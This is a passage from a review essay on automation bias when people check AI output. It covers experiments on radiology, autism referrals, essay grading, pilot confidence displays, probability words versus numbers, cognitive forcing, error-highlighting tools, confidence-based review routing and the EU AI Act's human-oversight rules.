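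*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans with and without an AI system's markings. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings in both cases. There were only three readers at each level of experience, so the difference between levels may partly reflect individual habits.

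When an AI aid misses a cancer, it gives the reader nothing to examine, as a false alarm would. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39% for cancers the AI had missed. Readers also looked at these images less, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view of automation bias as reduced attention. Of the findings in this section, this is the closest parallel to a wrong answer stated without a hedge.

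*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

Scoring methods in these experiments can exaggerate automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counts an answer as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. Some residents might have made the same mistake without the AI, and measuring how many would require a control group that worked without it.

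An error rate of 30% is also high for a working aid. Radiologists who noticed so many errors may have grown suspicious, which would make the bias look smaller than it is in practice. But the bias could also look larger, because 40 images give people little time to learn that an aid is poor, and no patient is harmed if they defer to it.

Readers changed their ratings much less in a study of a commercial product. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten residents assess images of 223 breasts without AI and then again, at least four weeks later, with a system that reported either no findings or a low, medium or high level of suspicion. The residents changed their rating in 9.7% of the 2,230 readings. With the system, they detected 82.3% of the breasts that two experts considered suspicious, up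 from 72.0% without it.

The product may have made fewer errors than Dratsch's simulated aid, but the procedure also differed. The residents had already committed to a rating, which the researchers showed them again beside the AI's output. Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggestion with the image, as reviewers usually do. The residents' second reading might also have improved somewhat without AI, which the study could not rule out because no group read the images twice without it.

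### Autism referrals, diagnoses and student essays

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, studied a tool that reads a child's clinical notes, underlines behaviours that match the criteria for autism, and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees decided whether to refer each of four children for an autism evaluation, two with the tool and two without. They were right in 62.5% of cases when the tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

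The second figure is based on only ten decisions, four of them correct, and the difference was not statistically significant. The tool was wrong about two of the children, whose cases may have been harder to judge. For one of them, clinicians made three correct decisions out of six without the tool and two out of six with it. That child's notes also contained a sentence, left in by mistake, saying that the child had autism.

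Experience also seemed to matter. When the tool was wrong, trainees got none of their four decisions right, while clinicians who had finished their training got four of six right. But when the tool was right, the trained clinicians were correct only 56% of the time, compared with 69% for the trainees. Leroy and colleagues suggest that experienced clinicians may sometimes be too sceptical of good advice. The numbers are too small to establish this, but clinicians who reject wrong advice may simply be more likely to reject any advice.

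Both groups were about as confident in their decisions when the tool was wrong as when it was right. Overall, they were more accurate without the tool (67% against 57%), although this difference could also be due to chance.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that a language model misled physicians in a randomised trial despite their training in AI. The trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compared physicians who received some erroneous recommendations with others whose recommendations contained no errors. Both groups could choose whether to consult the model. Under the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the people grading the diagnoses did not know which physicians had received the erroneous advice. Because all the physicians had AI training, the trial can't show whether that training reduced the harm.

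A percentage alone can influence people's judgments of things it doesn't measure. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same student essay with one of four reports from a fictitious AI detector. The report put the essay's AI content at 7% or 87%, and either highlighted four stock sentences in red, with a prompt to review them, or highlighted nothing.

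| Report | Essay score (0 to 100) | Language (1 to 7) | Logical structure (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, no highlights | 73.3 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 7%, red highlights | 71.9 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| 87%, no highlights | 60.6 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 87%, red highlights | 51.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

A teacher who believes a machine wrote an essay has some reason to mark it down for originality, but less reason to mark it down for logical structure, since the words are the same whoever wrote them. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study made a similarly weak inference when they marked off-topic responses as factually wrong.

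Highlighting made no clear difference to the score when the report showed 7%, but lowered it by nine points when the report showed 87%. Teachers apparently treated the highlighting as evidence once the high percentage had made them suspicious. The experiment can't show which teachers were in error, because there was no correct score and no group marked the essay without a report. The 87% report may have lowered scores, the 7% report may have raised them, or both. Only 16 of the teachers had used such a detector before, so people who know how often detectors fail might react less.

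### Pilots with a confidence display

If people defer to machines because they can't tell good advice from bad, an obvious remedy is to display the machine's confidence. In an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output. Leroy and colleagues plan to show their model's certainty beside its labels, since the tested version did not display it.

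McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, argued that people who know only a system's overall reliability find it hard to decide whether to follow it in a particular case. They tested pilots who had to respond to in-flight icing with advice from an automated aid. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others had a continually updated display of its confidence. Conference slides from the NDIA, an American defence-industry association, describe this display as showing both the current confidence level and its recent trend.

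Tatasciore and colleagues reported that pilots with the confidence display were less prone to automation bias. However, many of these pilots said they rejected all low-confidence advice, which caught the errors but also discarded correct advice.

The strategy was defensible, because the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. In a choice between two options, a person could follow the high-confidence advice and do the opposite of the low-confidence advice, which would be right 75% of the time, without examining any evidence. Likewise, the teacher with the quiz answers saves no time by checking an answer that is this likely to be wrong.

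Most hedged answers are more accurate than that. In the 12-error example, a reviewer who followed the pilots' rule would reject more good outputs than bad ones. Whether the rule makes sense depends on how accurate the doubtful advice is, and the wording of a hedge seldom indicates that.

Researchers have since combined a confidence display with advice from a language model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. According to the trial registry DecenTrialz, the intervention told physicians the model's baseline accuracy and gave a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Because the intervention combined the two, the trial cannot separate the effect of the signals from that of the accuracy information. Kim and colleagues' experiment had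 a similar ambiguity, since a few hedges seemed to make people more careful with every answer.

### Graded alarms and coloured dots

An ordinary alarm has two states, such as "ok" and "too high". A likelihood alarm adds at least one state in between, such as "potentially too high", which works much like a hedge. Wiczorek and Manzey found in 2014 that people performed better with likelihood alarms than with two-state ones. Tatasciore and colleagues think this was because the extra state helped people estimate how likely a real problem was, and so decide whether to respond.

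Bartlett and McCarley found no such benefit. Their participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with an aid that gave its own answer and indicated how strong the evidence was. The aid expressed this strength as a numerical rating in a 2017 paper, and as a percentage or a likelihood ratio such as 39:1 in a 2019 paper. None of these formats improved people's use of the aid. Endsley and Kiris had reported a similar null result in 1994, in a study of expert systems for fighter aircraft.

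Vague wording is unlikely to explain the null results, because confidence was given as a percentage, which leaves much less room for interpretation than "probably" does.

### Two hundred missions with a fallible planner

Tatasciore and colleagues ran the most useful experiment for separating the possible effects of reported confidence. In it, 131 undergraduates with an average age of 20 chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. The weights of these factors varied between missions, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's figures.

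An automated aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A. Participants had up to 25 seconds to accept it or choose Plan B, and then learned whether they and the aid had been right. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had left out a relevant condition, miscalculated its effect, or both.

For 67 participants, the Recommender also reported that it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The other 64 saw no confidence information. The researchers told the first group that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the Recommender's accuracy matched those figures exactly. Each label appeared on half the missions, and 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations were labeled "somewhat confident". By the measures used for language models, this is perfect calibration with an AUROC of 0.70.

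Each participant did half the missions with a brief display and half with a full one. The brief display showed only how much weight the aid gave each factor. The full display also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor, the scores it had calculated, and the conditions it had taken into account. If the aid had failed to account for rain, for example, the rain symbol was on the map but missing from the aid's graph. Some correct recommendations contained a harmless error of this kind, so participants couldn't just reject a plan whenever they found a discrepancy.

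| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c | Seconds per correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief display, no confidence | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | −0.23 | 11.9 |
| Brief display, confidence | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | −0.27 | 11.4 |
| Full display, no confidence | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | −0.40 | 10.7 |
| Full display, confidence | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | −0.39 | 10.7 |

Confidence information had no detectable overall effect on accuracy, decision time, workload, trust or ratings of usability. The full display improved all of these, and would raise the number of correct choices in 100 missions from about 82 or 83 to between 86 and 87.

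That whole improvement came from participants accepting more correct recommendations. They rejected practically the same share of wrong ones with either display, even though the full display made the aid's errors visible. This is disappointing for an employer who wants reviewers to catch mistakes, and it would not have shown up in an overall accuracy score. Two earlier studies by members of the same team also found that fuller explanations made people more willing to agree with the aid.

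The brief display may not have improved accuracy at all. Participants had chosen the better vehicle in 82% to 84% of practice missions without the aid, taking about 14 seconds each. With the aid and the brief display they were faster but no more accurate. (There were only 20 practice missions and they came first, so the comparison is rough.)

### Participants used the labels, but judged no better

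Despite the lack of an overall effect, participants' decisions changed from one mission to the next, depending on which label they saw.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief display, "somewhat confident" | 85% | 74% | 1.76 | −0.17 |
| Brief display, "highly confident" | 89% | 62% | 1.60 | −0.48 |
| Full display, "somewhat confident" | 89% | 75% | 1.99 | −0.29 |
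| Full display, "highly confident" | 93% | 67% | 2.01 | −0.57 |

When the aid's advice was labeled only somewhat confident, participants rejected more of it, both right and wrong. They also took roughly half a second to a second longer over correct decisions and found the missions more demanding. The size of the delay is approximate because the decision times in the paper's tables don't fully agree. Despite the extra time, participants' ability to tell good plans from bad ones (d′) did not differ reliably between the labels.

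Supervisory-monitoring theory predicts that "somewhat confident" would prompt participants to check the evidence, so the full display should have helped most on those missions. It raised d′ by 0.23 on those missions and by 0.41 on the "highly confident" ones. This difference is the opposite of what the theory predicts, but it could easily be due to chance. The pattern looks more like the shift in criterion that the attentional account allows for.

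A shift in criterion can still be worthwhile when the labels carry information, as these did. Suppose a participant has a d′ of 2.0 for each kind of mission, about the average in the group without confidence information, and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. She could choose correctly at most 87.3% of the time with one threshold for all missions, and 88.8% with the best threshold for each label. Using separate thresholds would prevent about one mistake in eight and raise her d′ over all missions to about 2.2.

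The experiment was too small to reliably detect the modest gain that an ideal user would have obtained. Average d′ was 1.98 with confidence information and 1.99 without it, and the margin of error on the difference was about 0.3, so the result rules out only a large benefit.

By the same calculation, participants' average criterion for "somewhat confident" advice (−0.23) was almost exactly the best value (−0.2), but their criterion for "highly confident" advice was −0.53 when it should have been about −1.1. They were too suspicious of highly confident recommendations, which were right nine times in ten. Accepting these more readily would have let through a few more wrong plans and many more right ones, which is an improvement only if wrong plans do no special harm.

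### Does a second task explain the conflict?

Tatasciore and colleagues propose a reason why graded alarms helped but their own confidence labels did not. People in the alarm studies were also doing another task without automation. They may have felt they had less time to verify each alarm, and so relied more on its stated likelihood. Someone with no other task can examine the evidence herself, so she gains little from being told how good the advice probably is.

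The mission task fits this explanation well. Participants had all the evidence on the screen and used less than half of the 25 seconds available. They couldn't carry time over between missions, so deciding quickly on a "highly confident" recommendation left no extra time to check a doubtful one. The experiment therefore left out most of the benefit a hedge can have by directing limited checking time to where it is needed.

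But nobody has confirmed the explanation by changing only the number of tasks. Besides including a second task, Wiczorek and Manzey's study differs from the others in comparing a three-level alarm with a two-level one, in a setting where people had to notice that something was wrong, whereas Bartlett and McCarley asked for a judgement about every image. Any of these differences could account for the conflict.

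McGuirl and Sarter's low-confidence advice was wrong so often that simply rejecting it improved decisions, which explains their result without reference to a second task. In the mission experiment, a participant who rejected every "somewhat confident" recommendation would have been right on 90% of one half of the missions and 40% of the other. Her average would have been 65%, compared with 75% if she had accepted every recommendation.

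Tatasciore and colleagues suggest repeating their mission task with a second task added. A good version would vary the workload and whether confidence labels are shown, and count how many wrong recommendations participants reject under each label. Busy participants might use the labels to catch more errors among recommendations marked low-confidence but miss more among those marked high-confidence.

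### From a mission display to a paragraph of text

The confidence information in the mission experiment should have been easier to use than a language model's hedges. The aid used two fixed phrases, always in the same place, and participants knew what each meant, whereas readers disagree widely about what ordinary hedges mean. The Recommender's labels were also perfectly calibrated, and participants found out after every mission whether the advice had been right. A reviewer often never finds out whether an answer she accepted was wrong, so she has little chance to learn how far to trust a model's "I'm not sure". If people gained so little under these conditions, there is no reason to expect hedges alone to do better in similar work.

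Checking AI text can take much longer, though. The students could verify a recommendation in seconds from figures on the screen, whereas a lawyer may need an hour to trace a precedent. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. A reviewer with a long queue and slow checks would therefore have more to gain from an accurate hedge than the students did, and more to lose from a misplaced one. She also has other demands on her time, a condition that Tatasciore and colleagues think makes confidence information more useful.

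Differences in error rates also limit the comparison. The mission aid was wrong in 25% of cases and Dratsch's aid in 30%, while a good model on routine work may be wrong far less often. Half of the Recommender's advice carried the weaker label, and the researchers say a rare label might have affected people differently. An occasional "I'm not sure" could stand out more than one on every second answer.

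Rejecting a wrong plan gave participants the right answer automatically, as it did with Kim and colleagues' yes-or-no questions. In review work, rejecting an error rarely reveals the correct answer.

The benefit of the full display is the hardest finding to apply to language models. Its graphs showed the aid's actual calculation, including its mistakes, so participants could compare them with the map. A language model's explanation is more text from the same model and may not describe how the model reached its answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that long explanations made people more confident in an answer without making them better at judging whether it was correct. A closer equivalent to the full display would be the source passage, intermediate figures or test results, shown beside the claim that depends on them.

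The way people responded to the labels probably does carry over. In both the mission task and Kim and colleagues' experiment with medical answers, an expression of doubt made people less willing to accept the advice it accompanied, but no better at telling whether that advice was right. The two studies used different machines, tasks and participants, and one used ordinary hedges in prose.

The form of the display may matter too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or the communication of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported better interpretability and diagnostic accuracy, but 22 found that some formats added to people's mental workload or led them to infer more certainty than the AI's output justified. The counts overlap, and they combine confidence scores with different aids, such as heatmaps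 over suspected lesions, so they don't show which way of expressing uncertainty works best.

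## Experiments that compare ways of presenting uncertainty

A fair test of two ways to display uncertainty uses the same answers and changes only the display. This is hard to arrange. For example, marking doubtful words usually requires a different estimate of uncertainty, and a different graphic, than printing a single percentage.

### The whole answer, each step or each word

Villavicencio and colleagues, whose experiment came up briefly above, compared three levels of detail. They gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Everyone saw the same answers, with links and a search box, and 48 people saw nothing else. The other three groups of 48 also saw one of these displays:

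- for the whole answer, a percentage stated by the model, drawn as a bar;
- for each reasoning step, a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage;
- for each word, red shading that grew darker as the word's token probability fell.

The paper's text and one of its tables give somewhat different figures for how many right and wrong answers people accepted. The two acceptance rows below are therefore calculated from agreement and accuracy, which is possible because half of the answers were right. For the group without a display, the share of right answers accepted is 0.674 + 0.657 − 0.5, or 83%. The paper does not report d′ or c, but both can be calculated from these shares.

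| | No display | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Right answers accepted | 83% | 77% | 82% | 88% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 52% | 54% | 52% | 58% |
| d′ | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| c | −0.50 | −0.43 | −0.48 | −0.69 |

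Shading the words made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and barely changed how well they could tell the two apart. This is probably because a model assigns high probability to most words in a fluent answer even when the answer is wrong, so most of the text looks reliable. Some participants used the shading to decide where to look, while others called it "visual noise".

The diagram of reasoning steps had no effect on agreement but reduced checking. The figure for link clicks fell from 55.7% without a display to 31.8% with the diagram, and the figure for web searches fell from 34.2% to 24.7%. (The paper treats the link figures as shares of answers, but one of its tables gives an upper limit above 100%, so they may be average clicks per answer.) People seem to have studied the diagram instead of outside sources. One wrote that the tool had summarised "all key information".

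That substitution did little measurable harm here, since accuracy was about the same in both groups. But the questions were so hard that checking may not have helped much. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of the answers wrong. On questions that a linked page would answer, a display that halves the use of links could do much more harm.

These results don't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because each display also had its own method of estimating uncertainty and its own graphic. The researchers defend this design as realistic. The diagram also set out arguments for and against the answer, and people may have responded to those instead of the percentages. The scores were often overconfident because the researchers chose not to correct them. A cleaner test would estimate confidence once for each claim, then show one group the separate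 figures and another group only their average.

### Words or numbers

"Probably" and "75%" can lead to different decisions simply because a reader takes "probably" to mean something other than 75%. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, tried to rule this out by holding the probability fixed, using lottery tickets instead of AI advice. Each of their 200 participants drew five tickets, which would pay either 200 pence or nothing, and named the lowest price they would accept for each. Fifty-one participants saw the chance of winning as a number, and the other 149 saw a phrase from the IPCC's scale.

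| Chance of winning | Phrase | Expected value | Average price, numbers | Average price, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | exceptionally unlikely | 2p | 75p | 76p |
| 25% | unlikely | 50p | 98p | 89p |
| 50% | about as likely as not | 100p | 120p | 109p |
| 75% | likely | 150p | 154p | 140p |
| 99% | virtually certain | 198p | 173p | 163p |

At probabilities of 50% and above, people asked 10 to 14 pence less for the ticket when they read words instead of percentages, but the differences were significant only at the lenient 10% level. Part of the gap could come from interpretation, since participants took "likely" to mean 69% on average. Bodenberger and Thommes repeated the comparison with people who had translated the phrases roughly as intended (75% to 80% for "likely"), and weighted the groups to balance age and sex. The gap was then 14 pence at 50% and 23 pence at 75%, both significant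 at the usual 5% level.

Their explanation is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets whose odds are unclear. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 75% still can't be certain the writer meant that.

If the result carries over to AI output, a reviewer will accept an answer less readily when the model calls it "likely" to be right than when it gives 75%. Accepting answers less readily isn't always an improvement. Giving the chance in words instead of numbers moved the average price closer to the ticket's expected value when the chance was 50%, but further from it when the chance was 75%. Reviewers can also check an answer, whereas the participants could only price their tickets.

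Probability words also imply recommendations. "Doubtful" draws attention to the chance that something will not happen, and "possible" to the chance that it will, even when both describe the same odds. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability. It also tested an earlier finding that forecasters who use numbers keep more credibility than those who use words. This was true when an event forecast as unlikely happened anyway. When an event forecast as unlikely did not happen, forecasters who used words kept more credibility. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

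Ulmer and colleagues note that when expressing uncertainty, speakers tend to prefer words while listeners prefer numbers, and that people often use multiples of five as approximations. A figure such as 65% from a machine may therefore look more precise than it is, and readers who are uncomfortable with numbers may misunderstand it.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, ran a much larger comparison with AI answers. Their 5,151 American participants each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, which was either right or wrong. Depending on the group, it came with one of the following:

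- a label of high or low confidence;
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble;
- a figure of 85% or 30%;
- icons for sources;
- source icons with a sentence that sounded confident or doubtful;
- nothing.

Participants rated the accuracy of a chatbot's answer and their trust in the chatbot, then rated their trust again after learning whether the answer was right. The displays had small effects on the first ratings, but these effects disappeared once participants knew this. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whichever display they saw. They didn't have to accept, reject or check any answers, so the experiment can't show which display helps people catch errors.

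Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Most preferred percentages to labels, but they disagreed about what a percentage measured. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A reader who believes this will check less when she sees a high percentage, even if she correctly reads it as high confidence.

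The choice of format also affects what the model reports. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in situations that gave it reason to be unsure. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number. GPT-5 had the opposite weakness in Tao and colleagues' test, so a developer would have to test a model in both formats before asking which one readers prefer.

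### Deciding before seeing the advice

Changing the format doesn't stop a reviewer from skimming. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this by interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think it through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it takes the form of checklists and pauses before a doctor makes a diagnosis.

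Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing conditions. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient on three quarters of the questions. In one condition, people made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

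For comparison, other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Some of them also saw a statement such as "The AI is 60% confident in its suggestion" whenever the AI was uncertain. The statement made no significant difference to any measure. The table combines the groups within each approach and covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove. The third row is estimated from the first two.

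| | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Right choice where the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right choice where the AI was right | 72% | 67% | 40% |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice | 64% | 48% | |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.95 | 3.19 |
| Trusted the AI (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 3.72 | |
| Would like to use it often (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 3.62 | 3.13 |

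Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, a larger gain than any hedge produced in the experiments with medical questions. Even with forcing, people did much worse when the AI was wrong than people without AI. Their overall score did not improve, apparently because they also used good advice somewhat less.

Forcing is therefore more useful when the AI is wrong more often. If people behaved as they did in this experiment, forcing would raise overall accuracy only when the AI erred on more than about a fifth of questions. That figure is rough because it relies on a five-point loss that could be partly due to chance. An employer might still want forcing at lower error rates if missing an error does far more harm than rejecting a right answer.

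Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex. They also gave these designs lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system, but those differences were not significant. Across all the designs, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chose between displays by asking users which they liked could easily pick the one with which users catch fewer errors.

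The benefit also varied with how much people enjoy demanding thought, which Buçinca and colleagues measured. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing helped both those who enjoy it more and those who enjoy it less to find the right ingredient to remove. Success on the whole task, which also required choosing the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11% in the first group. It rose from 3% to 6% in the second, a change that could be due to chance.

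The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't establish that deciding first is better than waiting. Deciding first can also take longer. If the teacher wrote her own answer to every quiz question before looking at the model's, it would take her four minutes to write an answer that she could have checked in one. For a long report, deciding first would mean writing the report. Deciding first suits short judgements, such as whether a scan looks suspicious, or a few outputs on which the model's confidence is low.

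### Help with finding and checking the doubtful part

A reviewer who accepts that a long answer is doubtful still has to find the doubtful claim and check whether it is correct. Highlights on code and translations addressed only the first task. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that also helps with the second.

U-Lens marks doubtful items in a model's text, which can be a single date, a whole sentence, or two statements that are inconsistent. It lists them by priority, and clicking one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. For example, the card might point out that a sentence about someone's legal career makes separate claims about the city, the firm and the number of firms. A statistical model trained on 7,059 examples sets the priorities for most items, using signals recorded while the language model wrote the text.

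Eighteen participants, aged 18 to 26, each reviewed two texts before handing them to an imaginary teammate. They could check only five items in each text. They used U-Lens for one text and a simpler display for the other, which labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays relied on the same statistical model, so the comparison mainly tests how U-Lens used that model's output.

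| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes for the whole task | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks spent on items without an error (of five) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements about the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the handover note (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

All of these differences were significant except the one in correct judgements. Nearly all the items that participants checked with U-Lens contained an error, but they still misjudged more than a quarter of the items they checked. As with the translators, directing people to an error did not ensure that they recognised it.

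Participants followed U-Lens's main suggestion for how to check an item in only 43 of 90 cases, and some used its cards mainly to work out what to ask or search for. Thirteen said it drew their attention to details, such as a birthplace, that they would have assumed were right.

The system also narrowed participants' reading. Six worried about losing track of the text as a whole or missing errors that U-Lens had not marked, and one said there was "no way" they would verify an unmarked sentence. The paper reports how many of the participants' checks were of real errors, but not what share of all the errors they found. A display could do very well on the first measure and still lead people to miss several serious errors.

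The study was also small, and the averages for wasted checks are consistent with 16 participants rather than 18, so the analysis may leave out two people. The texts were biographies, historical events and scientific explanations, the same three kinds the statistical model had trained on, and the researchers avoided texts with very few or very many errors. U-Lens combined finer marking, ranking, explanations and advice, so it's unclear which of them helped. The tests that gave people reasons for advice suggest that it could matter whether a card points to evidence the reviewer can inspect or only adds more text.

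### How often a warning can appear

No study cited here identifies how many hedges it takes before people stop paying attention. The closest evidence comes from computer security, where people pay less attention to warnings, and comply with them less, as the warnings are repeated. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested warnings that a browser extension added to ChatGPT and Claude, cites this research and recommends cutting redundant warnings and letting users control how often they appear. Its participants saw the warnings for only about a week, which is too short to tell whether they would have kept noticing them.

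The standard notice that "AI can make mistakes" appears with every answer. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people may stop noticing such disclaimers, or may even trust a system more because it seems open about its limits. The paper presents both as possibilities, not results.

The "cry-wolf" research on alarms suggests that the share of warnings that are false probably matters as well as their number. That share rises as a model improves if it keeps hedging right and wrong answers at the same rates. Suppose a model hedges 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If 200 of its 1,000 answers are wrong, it hedges 160 wrong answers and 80 right ones, so a third of its hedges are false warnings. If a better model with the same hedging rates gets only 20 of 1,000 answers wrong, it hedges 16 wrong answers and 98 right ones. False warnings then make up 86% of its hedges, although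 the hedges separate right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

A developer could have the model hedge only when its confidence is very low. A larger share of the hedges would then be justified, but the model would leave more of its errors unhedged. A field test would need to run for months, vary how often hedges appear and what share of them are justified, and record whether reviewers still check the hedged outputs at the end.

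### Sending doubtful outputs to a full review

All the displays so far depend on a reviewer noticing a signal and responding to it sensibly. An alternative is to use the confidence score to decide how much checking each output gets before anyone reads it. Outputs that score below a threshold get a full review, and the rest get little or no checking. Reviewers then don't have to interpret words like "probably", and they can't skip a warning when they're busy.

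Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and a full review finds 90% of the errors in the outputs it covers. These figures are invented.

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Wrong | Errors a full review would find | Reviews per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 80% | 150 | 63 | 57 | 2.6 |
| 80% to 95% | 250 | 25 | 22 or 23 | 11 |
| above 95% | 600 | 12 | 11 | 56 |

With a threshold of 80%, reviewers read 150 outputs and find 57 errors, compared with 13 or 14 if they had read 150 at random. Under the teacher's rule for setting the threshold, if a missed error costs 20 times as much as a review, a review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 1/(0.9 × 20), or about 6%. Outputs in the middle group are wrong 10% of the time, so the threshold should be 95%. Reviewers would then read 400 outputs and find 79 errors.

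A confidence threshold works only as well as the score behind it. Meyer and colleagues found that rewording the request for a percentage can move answers across the threshold, so a team should set the threshold with the exact wording it will use in practice. Mistakes that a model makes confidently and repeatedly will pass any threshold.

Routing also leaves some errors undetected. At a threshold of 80%, the 850 outputs that nobody reviews contain 37 errors, and no record would reveal them. Reviewers therefore need to check a random sample of those outputs as thoroughly as they check the doubtful ones. In a sample of 100, they should expect about four errors. Finding 12 would be strong evidence that the scores are less reliable than the team believed. Finding none would be encouraging, but the 850 outputs could still contain up to about 24 errors.

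The sample requires 100 reviews and directly catches only about four errors, so it is mainly useful for testing the threshold. It works best if the sampled outputs are mixed into the ordinary queue without a label. A reviewer who knew an output had scored above 80% might skim it, as some U-Lens users skimmed unmarked text. Mixing them in also stops her from assuming that everything in the queue is doubtful.

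The food-assistance simulation described earlier covered a related arrangement, but it assumed how well reviewers would perform. An experiment could give two groups of reviewers the same outputs and the same total time. It would show one group the model's confidence and use that confidence to choose which outputs the other group reviews, then count the errors that remain.

### What European law requires

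Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess loan applicants. Providers must build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system gives people information or recommendations for their decisions.

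The article doesn't prescribe hedges, percentages or any other display. A provider could try to meet the duty with a training course or a standing notice, but making people aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not reliably prevent automation bias, and Buçinca's participants improved when the procedure changed.

These duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The delay gives providers more time to test whether a display helps overseers catch errors.

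### The evidence for each design choice

| Design choice | Finding | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Shading words raised agreement with right and wrong answers; a diagram of steps reduced checking; accuracy did not change detectably | Moderate for these displays, weak for level of detail itself: one experiment with 192 people, in which method and graphic also changed |
| Words or numbers | Words made people value the same medium or high chance less | Weak for AI review: one lottery experiment with 200 people; the large chatbot experiment measured only perceptions |
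| Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice | More right choices when the AI was wrong, no overall gain, higher perceived complexity | Moderate: one randomised experiment with 199 people and a simulated AI |
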